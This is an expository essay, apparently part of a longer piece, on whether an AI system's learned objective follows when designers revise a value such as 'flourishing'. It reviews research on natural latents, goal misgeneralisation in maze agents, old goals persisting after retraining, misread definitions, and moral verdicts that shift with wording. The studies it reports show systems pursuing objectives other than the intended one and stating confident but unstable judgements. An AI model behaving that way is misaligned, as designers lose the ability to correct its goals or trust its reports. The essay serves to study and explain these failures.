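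The post calls a concept like the exact temperature a *stochastic* natural latent and one like the coarser version a *deterministic* natural latent. When the conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The post announced a proof for the approximate case in August 2025, but one step in that proof was invalid. A new proof followed in August 2026.

If the new proof is right, two agents with a shared stochastic concept also share a coarser concept that they can translate reliably. But the coarsening may remove distinctions that people care about. Two accounts of flourishing could share a coarse concept that settles all the easy cases but omits the difference between Ana and someone who is satisfied and has plenty of options.

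### Does flourishing satisfy the conditions?

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects the theory to values through the *pointers problem*. The things people value are latent variables in their own models of the world, not low-level states of the universe. Someone who wants her friends to do well, for example, is not thinking about the positions of atoms. A system meant to pursue her goal has to find something in its own model that corresponds to her friends and to their doing well.

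Wentworth and Lorell's examples of natural latents are physical or statistical, such as the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die. Temperature qualifies because it can be determined from any moderately large portion of the gas, and well-separated portions are nearly independent once it is known. These examples do not show that flourishing, or any other value, meets the same conditions.

The example of Ana shows what can go wrong even when a concept meets the conditions for a natural latent. Let X₁ record whether a person is satisfied and X₂ whether they have real options. In the training examples, everybody has both features or neither. Satisfaction is then an exact natural latent, because either variable reveals it and, once it is known, neither variable gives any further information about the other. Having real options is one for the same reason. By the theorem, each latent is a function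 of the other, so in these examples a person is satisfied if and only if they have real options.

This translation between a system that uses satisfaction and designers who think about options is correct for all the training examples but wrong in Ana's case. The guarantee covers only the distribution of observations on which the agents agree, so goal misgeneralisation can still occur outside it.

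A few people like Ana would hardly change the measured error. Suppose 49% of people have both features, 50% have neither and 1% are satisfied but have few options. Knowing only whether a person is satisfied then leaves an average uncertainty of 0.071 bits about their options, not much more than the 0.058 bits in the coin example. The best guess is right for 99% of people but wrong for everyone like Ana. Entropy is an average, so rare cases have little effect on it, even if they are the cases a new account of flourishing is meant to correct.

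A system with wider experience might know about people like Ana and predict both their satisfaction and their options correctly. Its model would then contain both the designers' concept and the old one. The theorem does not determine which concept the system's goal uses, or which one the system connects with the word "flourishing". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

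Redundancy may also fail for flourishing. If flourishing requires both satisfaction and real options, neither a satisfaction questionnaire nor a list of someone's options would be enough to establish it, because each covers only one of the two. Dividing the evidence differently, such as into two long periods of a person's life, might work better, but a person may flourish in one period and not in the other.

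The first theorem requires only that the designers' concept, here flourishing, satisfy redundancy and that the system's concepts satisfy mediation. The system's concepts could therefore include far more than flourishing and still determine it.

A translation that is guaranteed to exist may still be hard to find. The theorem allows B to use the whole of X₁, which is half the data, as its latent. A's concept is then a function of X₁, but finding that function may be as hard as learning the concept from scratch.

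Training may make translation easier. Ziyin and Chuang show that two deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, end up with the same internal representations up to a rotation when trained with a standard method, even if their sizes and training data differ. This happens even though most of the solutions that fit the data best do not match in this way. Their proof also suggests at least six ways the match can break down, and practical networks are not linear.

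### Inferring goals with the wrong concepts

People who use the same words can have different concepts. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the pointing fits all of these. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that fluent language is not enough to show that an AI system shares our concepts.

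They also describe young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and who believe the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly may therefore disagree about how to do it. Someone who overlooked the difference in their concepts might conclude that one of them didn't care about fairness.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) analyses this kind of mistake in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer infers a person's goals from their behaviour. For example, an observer who sees a pedestrian standing in a bike lane and wrongly assumes she knows what a bike lane is might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

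Let ζ be a record of what the person did, R the reward that represents what they want, and T a description of how the world responds to actions. The standard observer assumes that the person planned with an accurate T and calculates

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ)

Here P(ζ | R) is the product of the probabilities of the person's actions if they were planning well for R. But people often plan with a simplified picture of the situation, which Rane and colleagues call a *construal* and write as T̃. Their observer infers the reward and the construal together:

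P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

To calculate what this could change for flourishing, suppose a judge labels Ana as flourishing. Before seeing the label, the system assigns equal probability to the judge caring about satisfaction or about options, and to the judge knowing or not knowing how few options Ana has. A judge who did not know would assume that a satisfied person has options.

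| What the judge cares about | Knew about Ana's options? | Probability before | Would say Ana is flourishing? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Yes | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Satisfaction | No | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Options | Yes | 1/4 | No | 0 |
| Options | No | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |

The system should now give a probability of 2/3 to the judge caring about satisfaction and 1/3 to the judge caring about options. Because it is uncertain, it has a reason to treat the designers' new account as a better statement of what the judge wanted. If it had assumed that the judge knew everything, it would have been certain that the judge cared about satisfaction and would have had no such reason.

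Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart the two observers' results can be. Each observer ends up with a policy for acting in the real situation, and the difference in value between the policies is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms, and the last term measures the greatest mismatch between the real situation and the person's picture of it. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1. It allows large errors without showing that they occur, and it can be too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a door that the person wrongly believes is locked, the limit is 180, although no two policies could differ by more than 20.

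The simulations are better evidence. Rane and colleagues built three small grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks as obstacles. Some blocks contain lighter squares, called notches, that people can walk through. A simulated person either understands notches or treats every block as solid, and prefers either the pink or the yellow goal. This gives four scenarios, each with one path per grid.

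In the difficult scenario, a person prefers pink but does not understand notches. In one grid, she can reach the pink goal without using a notch, and she goes there. In the other two, she thinks she can't reach the pink goal, so she goes to the yellow one. The standard observer confidently concludes that she prefers yellow, because she chose it in two of the three grids. The observer that also infers her construal concludes, correctly, that she prefers pink. In the other scenarios, the two observers do about equally well.

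### How people did on the same task

Rane and colleagues then gave 100 people the same paths. The participants watched a replay of each path and answered two true-or-false questions, one about whether the person realised they could walk through notches and the other about whether they preferred the pink goal. The proportions who identified the preferred goal correctly were:

| Scenario | Correct |
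|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Across the four scenarios, participants' answers about goals correlated with the joint observer's at 0.970 (p = 0.029) and with the standard observer's at 0.757 (p = 0.242). Each correlation is based on only four points. The difficult scenario is more informative because most participants answered correctly, while the standard observer gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

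The instructions weaken the conclusion that people naturally reason in this way. Participants read that notches can be hard to see, that people might not pay attention to them, and that a goal might therefore seem inaccessible. They also read that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. Participants could apply this explanation without coming up with it themselves, and 30% still gave the wrong answer in the difficult scenario.

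The joint observer had a similar advantage, since the researchers had told it which feature people might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations contain too many such features to list by hand. Allowing for more misunderstandings also makes behaviour harder to interpret. If the simulated person had never recognised a route to the pink goal, the observer could not have inferred from her path which goal she preferred.

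The person in these grids lacks a fact about her surroundings, whereas designers who revise their account of flourishing may have known all the facts from the start. The experiment is therefore most relevant when the old judgements came from people who had overlooked something. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for government financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system should not infer that they don't want the money. Designers could record what each judge knew about a case, so that a system does not infer that a judge was indifferent to an option the judge didn't know someone had.

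Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths later tested a related idea with human judgements of value in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). They found that agents whose internal representations resemble people's learn ten kinds of value judgement more safely and generalise better. This supports the claim that shared concepts make values easier to learn. To test a reformulation, the researchers would also have to revise one of the values after the agents had learned it.

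## How a new formulation can fail to reach the learned objective

A system can share its designers' concepts and still fail to act on a new description of its goal. Training may have tied the goal to whichever feature was easiest to learn. Values the system learned early may persist after its goal changes and make new ones harder to acquire. The system may also keep interpreting a familiar word in its usual sense, without showing any doubt in its answers.

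Two 2026 studies provide evidence for these mechanisms. One changes an agent's goal by further training, and the other withholds a word's special meaning from a language model. However, neither study gives a trained system a better account of something it already values.

### Training picks out the salient feature

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find coloured shapes in mazes. The agent sees each maze, an eight-by-eight grid with random walls, as an image. It earns 1 for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for every step that doesn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes make twelve possible goals.

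The researchers trained 108 agents. Some learned a single goal for three million steps, and others went on to learn a second goal for three million more. The researchers trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which gives 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training does not determine most of these choices, because an agent trained to find red crosses earns the same reward whether it pursues crosses or red things.

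Each agent had a fairly consistent ranking of objects it had never learned to choose between. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Leaving out near ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Because the scores came from the agent's own choices, this figure doesn't measure how well its training predicts those choices.

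The rankings depended on which features the network learned most readily. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

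Early in training, the agent probably learns one feature of the goal faster than the other. Following that feature already leads it to the goal and earns the reward, so learning the other feature would add little reward, and training would hardly strengthen it. The agent would then associate the goal mainly with the feature it learned first, even though both were present every time.

The preference for shape probably comes from the type of network. Brown and Young used convolutional networks, which process images, and earlier studies had found that such networks rely on shape more than colour. There is no reason to expect a language model to share this bias, but it may well have others. If people's descriptions of their lives usually state how satisfied they are and leave their options implicit, a model that learns from them might link "flourishing" to satisfaction rather than to options.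 Nobody has tested this, and the maze experiment does not show which feature of a human value a language model would rely on.

### Old goals persist when the goal changes

Two-stage training is the closest these experiments come to revising a goal. The first goal still influenced agents' choices after they trained on the second, so they had not simply adopted the latest goal. For example, an agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents, which valued features of the first goal much more than comparable agents that had never trained on those features did.

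Old values also interfered with learning new ones when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young trained one agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. It could already find a red cross by looking for something red, so it had less need to learn about the shape. Reversing the order of the goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared a feature.

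This kind of failure can be hard to see in the training record. Most agents did worse for a while after the goal changed and then recovered, but some showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Anyone watching only the reward would conclude that these agents had adopted the new goal immediately, but they may still have been pursuing part of the old one.

### Predicting preferences from training

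Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call *latent policy gradients*, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The real networks have 4.8 million parameters, but the model describes each agent by ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape.

Let φ be a list of zeros and ones that marks an object's colour and shape. The agent gives the object the value

v = φ · Sw

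The *saliency matrix* S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), so a higher value makes success more likely.

The model then simulates training by gradually adjusting w to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

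The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards a little randomness, and the constant τ sets how much. Without it, training would push the goal's value up for ever. With it, J is highest when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If there is no distractor and training continues to that point, the new numbers are

w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target value in training and the value the agent already gives the goal, so training on an object that the agent already values highly changes very little. The rest of the formula divides the increase among the goal's features according to their salience.

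As an example with invented numbers, suppose the target value 1/τ is 1, every feature's value starts at 0, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Red and diamond each have a salience of 1, and cross has a salience of 3. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
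| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

An agent that trains only on red crosses divides the full value of 1 between red and cross in the ratio 1 to 3. If an agent has already learned to find red diamonds, it starts the second stage with red worth 0.5, so a red cross has half its target value before training on it begins. The remaining 0.5 divides in the same ratio, adding 0.125 to red and 0.375 to cross. Cross therefore ends up with half the value it has in the agent trained only on red crosses. Because diamond keeps its value from the first stage, this agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its latest goal was a cross.

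Brown and Young's formula gives a similar result with the numbers they fitted to their real agents. If every feature starts at zero, crosses have a value of 0.97 after training on red crosses alone. If training on red diamonds comes first, crosses have a value of only 0.36 and diamonds 0.60.

The model uses one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Among pairs that are not near ties, it identifies the preferred object in 79.03% of cases if the measure leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 87.71% if it includes them. These figures are for the agents used in the fitting, but the model's average error was almost the same for held-out agents. When fitted only to one-stage agents, the model also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents reasonably well.

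A version that considers only the last stage of training does clearly worse, at 71.69% or 77.28%, so earlier goals help explain the agents' choices. But a version that includes both stages and ignores their order does nearly as well as the full model, at 78.58% or 87.10%. An old goal therefore seems to persist mainly because the agent once trained on it. Coming first gives it a further advantage that is fairly small on average.

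The experiment was limited to one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with a single run for each sequence of goals. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes better than it suits most human values.

### What the model would predict for flourishing

Suppose that "satisfied" and "has real options" behave like the features of an object in a maze, with saliences of 3 and 1. The system first trains on people who have both. Satisfaction acquires a value of 0.75 and options a value of 0.25. The designers then revise their account of flourishing so that only options count, and train the system further. What happens next depends on whom they include:

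| Further training rewards helping | Satisfaction | Options |
|---|---|---|
| People who are satisfied and have options | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| People like Ben, who have options but are dissatisfied | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first row, nothing changes because the system already gives these people the full value of 1. It can get every training case right without learning anything from the new account. In the second row, the system comes to value options fully but does not stop valuing satisfaction. It would still have some reason to keep Ana satisfied, although the new account gives it none.

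To reduce the value of satisfaction, the designers need cases in which satisfaction is present but earns no reward. For example, the system could choose between someone like Ben and someone like Ana and earn a reward only for choosing Ben, which makes Ana a distractor. In the version of the model with distractors, training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's features. The more often the agent would still choose the distractor, the more strongly training lowers the value of its features. With the numbers above, satisfaction would at first lose value about twice as fast as options would gain it.

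These predictions come from an analogy and assume that a value such as flourishing is a sum of separate features, and that designers revise it by giving rewards. Designers who explain a new account of it to a language model in words may not change the model's parameters. The maze agents had no language, so their behaviour is evidence about how further training affects an old goal, but not about whether an explanation can change it.

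### When a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning

Contracts and manuals often give an ordinary word a special meaning and define it in only one place, so a language model that doesn't see the definition can misread the word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Wu and Xiao asked a language model whether this duty extends to a similar name that the exhibit leaves out. The model answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, but correctly when it also saw the definition.

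The researchers wrote vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group so that they could control what each word meant. Some words were common ones with a new meaning, some were invented, and some kept their usual meaning. Each multiple-choice question had four options and tested a consequence of the word's meaning in that setting. Without the definitions, two models made the following errors on the same 456 questions:

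| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Common words with new meanings caused more errors than invented words, which the models had never seen before. This suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. The models probably inferred an invented word's meaning from the passage, whereas a common word already had a meaning that made sense there. One of the four options often seemed right with that meaning, so nothing prompted the models to look for another. This explanation fits the errors, but Wu and Xiao examined only the models' answers, not their internal processing.

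Repeating the questions did not reliably expose the mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of a larger set of 761 questions wrong. The researchers then asked it each question ten more times, with settings that let its answers vary. For 93 of the 229 errors (41%), it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers left 142 of the errors uncorrected. This vote worked worst for common words with new meanings, where 65% of the errors remained.

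For another 61 of the 229 errors, all ten later answers were correct, so the first wrong answer did not always come from a consistent misreading.

The model's stated confidence was no more helpful. Wu and Xiao scored each possible warning sign by the probability that it is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For common words with new meanings, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.557 and low confidence scored 0.463, neither clearly different from chance. For invented words, they scored somewhat better, at 0.641 and 0.715, so the model's output showed more doubt when a word was unfamiliar.

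Another model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, gives a confidence score with each answer. These scores were a weak guide to its errors without the definitions (0.643) and a much better one with them (0.815). This may mean that Jev's confidence drops when it has trouble applying a definition but not when it lacks one. But Wu and Xiao point out that the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

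Asking a second model is also a weaker check than it seems. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with an expected 29% if their errors had been unrelated. A familiar word can mislead both models in the same way, even though they come from different companies.

The researchers also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to explain each word before answering. This corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones, so accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%. When the model was given the real definitions, its accuracy was 96.6%. Part of that improvement may come from wording that the definitions share with the correct options. But on 180 questions where a screen found no such overlap, the real definitions still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanations lowered it to 54.4%.

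Real contracts were harder. In one set of 1,500 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra made 320 errors without the definitions. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of these but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of a contract, such as an exhibit, so the definition alone may not be enough.

Some of the contract questions were also faulty. Language models drafted most of the questions and answers in the study. An author checked 27 of them, mostly ones that two other models had disagreed about, and judged 14 invalid or not well enough supported by the source. The invented vocabularies had fewer problems, and removing the faulty questions did not change the number of errors that DeepSeek repeated ten times.

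### What a missing definition shows about a revised goal

Nobody told these models that the words had new meanings. A careful person given only a clause about "Trademarks" might well make the same mistake. When a prompt did state a new meaning, the two GPT models in the study almost always followed it. The experiments therefore show that models rely on a word's usual meaning without signalling doubt, but not that models fail to understand a revision.

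Even a clearly explained account can be missing from the system's context when it is needed. Suppose designers put their account of flourishing in a policy document, and the charity's system later reads an email that asks it to help Ana flourish. If the document is not in the system's context, the system may again interpret flourishing as satisfaction. Systems that work with long documents often retrieve only a few relevant passages for each question. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the retrieved passages included the necessary definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

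The failure would then be hard to detect, because the system would sound confident about Ana and would probably give the same advice if asked again. But applying the result to flourishing requires a further inference. A contract stipulates what "Trademarks" means, whereas the designers claim to have understood flourishing better. A system might treat such a claim differently from a stipulation, even when it has been given the full account.

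### Facts that work in only one direction

Designers could try to avoid the missing definition by training the new account into the model, so that the model no longer depends on a document. This might not work. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" may be unable to use it in the order "B is A".

Researchers invented 30 facts about fictitious people with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first. They wrote 30 versions of each fact. After training on facts that began with the description, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. After training on facts that began with the name, it gave the right description for a name 50% of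 the time, but never the right name for a description. It also did not assign the correct name a detectably higher probability than a random one.

The failure occurred only with facts stored in the model's parameters. When the prompt contained "A is B", the model could immediately answer a question about B, so it could make the reverse inference.

Berglund and colleagues also tested instructions, which are closer to goals. They trained models on statements such as "answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see" a question about a favourite childhood book, along with many examples of such instructions in use. The models gave the required answer to new questions more than 80% of the time when the instruction mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it mentioned the answer first, which the researchers attribute to chance. The instruction's content was the same in both cases,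 so its word order alone determined whether it affected behaviour.

GPT-4, a much more capable model, showed a similar asymmetry when asked about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers did not know what was in its training data, so they treated this as tentative evidence.

We can explain the failure with a simple picture in which the model's knowledge is a table that links each possible input to each possible output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a separate link from Bob to Alice, which the training did not change.

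An early remedy for the reversal curse was to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the word order of training text but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, and reported much better results on reversed questions. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) still described the curse as a problem for language models of any size, although it relied on earlier evidence.

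By 2026 the problem looked less fundamental. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models learned inverse relations but had trouble with the order of the text. When the training data included both orders, the models answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a model to answer some reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. They added statements to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

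In the table of links, the added statements connect Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob. With the original fact, they supply three of the four possible links between the two names. The training method tends towards the mathematically simplest table that fits the data, and when three links are positive, the fourth is also positive in the simplest table. Ma and colleagues prove this for a very small model, assuming it already represents relations such as "husband" and "wife" as opposites. The remedy is only partial, since their larger model still failed on about half the questions.

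The reversal curse suggests that a model trained on "flourishing is having real options" might give the new account when asked what flourishing is, yet fail to connect a description of someone's options to flourishing. The curse may not apply here, because the experiments tested recall of particular names and phrases, whereas "flourishing" and "options" are common words that a model has already seen together in many orders.

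*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that reversing a statement by swapping A and B does not always produce a valid one. If the designers had said only that flourishing people have real options, it would not follow that everyone with real options is flourishing, and a system would be right not to draw that conclusion about Ben.

### Finding the cause of a failure

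If the charity's system still advises keeping Ana satisfied, its designers can repeat the question with the new account of "flourishing" in the prompt. If the advice improves, that suggests the system had been using the word's usual meaning or could not retrieve the new account from its training. If its answer states that Ana is not flourishing in the new sense but the advice stays the same, a preference left over from earlier training is a more likely explanation.

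A wrong verdict on Ana in the test might not come from an old preference, because a model can have the right definition and still apply it wrongly, as the contract questions showed. Good advice could also depend entirely on the prompt, so to find out whether the learned objective has changed, the designers have to remove the account from the prompt and ask about someone like Ana again.

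## What happens to moral judgements when the question is reworded

Suppose the charity's system changes its verdict on Ana after its designers restate the goal. The new account of flourishing may have caused the change, but the new wording alone might have been enough. Researchers can measure the effect of wording with a pure rewording, which keeps the content fixed and so should not change a stable judgement. This is the easiest reformulation to test because nobody has to decide whether the new version is better or still about the same subject.

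Several recent studies have put reworded moral questions to language models and recorded the models' stated verdicts. None of them trained a model to pursue a goal and then reworded that goal.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. Each model read the facts and one of four proposals, then had to answer "agree" or "disagree". They asked for 30 answers to each version.

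Two of the proposals are "he should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store". A model that agrees with one should disagree with the other. The remaining two are longer and mention the man's aim: he should save his daughter even if that means robbing the store, or he should not save her if that means robbing it.

Elkins and Chun convert all the answers to a common scale. Let d be 1 if the model agrees with the proposal and 0 if it disagrees. The score a equals d for a proposal without "not", and 1 − d for a proposal with "not". A model therefore scores 1 if it agrees that the man should rob the store, and also if it disagrees that he should not. Let P(f) be the share of answers that score 1 under wording f. The *Negation Sensitivity Index* (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest shares:

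NSI = max P(f) − min P(f)

It is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if some change of wording reverses every answer. For the robbery, the shares were:

| Proposal | Small open-weight models | US commercial models | Chinese-origin models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| He should not rob the store | 100% | 98% | 41% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob | 100% | 44% | 20% |
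| He should not save his daughter if he must rob | 98% | 0% | 50% |

For the US models as a group, the index is 0.98 − 0.00 = 0.98 over all four wordings and 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 over the two short ones. The second figure better measures the effect of "not", because the longer wordings also add an aim and a condition.

Across all 14 dilemmas, the four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) scored 24% under "should", 77% under "should not" and 100% under the longer negative wording. The US commercial models scored 25%, 34% and 57%. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 73% of the time under "should" but 59% under "should not", so a survey that used only one wording could exaggerate how far models share values.

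Claude Haiku 4.5 was also unstable, with an index of 0.71, compared with 0.86 for the two worst small models and 0.18 for GPT-5.1. Many models reported 80% to 95% confidence even though their verdicts changed with the wording, so their stated confidence would not have warned a user that they were unstable.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. Grok 4.1's index was 57% lower with reasoning (0.20) than without it (0.47), but this is a single pair of models. Seven models were no less sensitive to wording when the randomness was removed from their answers, so chance does not explain why their answers changed.

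### What the yes/no measure gets wrong

Someone can reject "Ana should not take up gardening" without believing that she should take it up, since gardening may be permissible but not required. A coherent judge who thinks an act is optional would disagree with both short proposals, scoring 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The index would then be 1, its highest value, even though the judge had not changed their mind.

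Two annotators read 198 of the models' responses, including the explanations, and classified each model's real position, with the project lead settling disagreements. They found only one response that treated the act as permissible but not required, so optional acts are unlikely to explain the large swings, at least in these dilemmas.

The yes/no score counted 102 of the responses as endorsing the act, but the annotators found that 39 of these (38%) did not endorse it, and 25 of the 39 opposed it. For example, a model could disagree with the statement that the man should not rob the store, which counted as endorsing the robbery, and then explain why robbery is wrong. Answers and explanations conflicted in 32% of the small models' responses in the sample, compared with less than 5% for the US and Chinese-origin groups.

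The corrected figures are much less dramatic. According to the human labels, models endorsed the act 34% of the time under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the longer negative wording. Under the negative wordings, all three groups of models actually endorsed the act at similar rates, between 32% and 36%. The small models therefore did not start to favour robbery and the other acts when the question used "should not".

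A score of 77% under "should not" means that the small models agreed with the "should not" proposal 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". Elkins and Chun interpret this as a failure to process "not", but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce the same numbers. In either case, the answers are weak evidence of how the models would judge the act.

Requiring models to answer before explaining may have made the problem worse. Designers repeating the test also can't simply ask another model to classify the responses. When Elkins and Chun tried this with GPT-4o mini, it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal, so its labels had the same flaw as the yes/no score.

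### Telling the same story differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also ask for more information.

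Models sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same question again, so the researchers measured this first. They also varied the format of the question for a smaller sample of posts. The results were:

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's usual language | 21.3% |
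| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or answer categories | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdict no more often than asking the same question again, but retelling the story or changing the format changed it much more often. Of the verdicts that changed when the posts were edited, 58% also reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

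Close cases were the least stable. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. The cases that lead designers to revise an account of flourishing are likely to be close ones like Ana's, where there are reasons both to call her flourishing and to deny it. A system that looks stable on easy cases could therefore still be unstable on hers.

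van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant. This explains the third-person results better than the first-person ones, because the original posts were already in the first person. Those rewrites mainly removed the forum's slang, and the instructions to the model changed to match. Models may simply judge a story differently when it no longer looks like a post from that forum. The researchers also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly alter how responsible or deliberate someone seems, although two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten posts thought all of them preserved the main conflict.

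The 55% figure needs similar care because, without answer categories, models gave advice in their own words and another model had to infer a verdict from it. Two people who classified 100 of these responses agreed on only 66%. But part of the change is probably real. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% gave no clear verdict, because models tended to offer support and practical suggestions instead. The charity's system might likewise classify Ana as not flourishing when its designers ask for a verdict, but not mention that judgement when someone asks for advice.

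Remarks meant to sway the verdict sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when they read the original post. The rewrite replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models then blamed him. The new remark adds evidence about his attitude, so the edit was more than a rewording and some change in the verdict may have been reasonable.

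Reasoning models did not do clearly better. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample the researchers used to test formats. This need not contradict the result for Grok. A model can reason step by step to work out how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, but more reasoning may not settle a dispute in which both sides have a point.

Translation is a more extreme rewording, because it changes every word. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages and scored their judgements against human ones from 0 to 1. On machine translations of two English collections of moral questions, the models scored best in English. On translations of a Chinese collection, they scored best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Because the scores differed on the same questions,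 some verdicts must have changed with the language, but the scores do not show how many.

The largest gap that Farid and colleagues report is between 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. Speakers of each language supplied their own judgements for the collection behind this result, so the correct answers could differ between languages. The comparison therefore tests whether models know local opinion, not whether rewording a question changes their answers.

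### Changes that ought to matter

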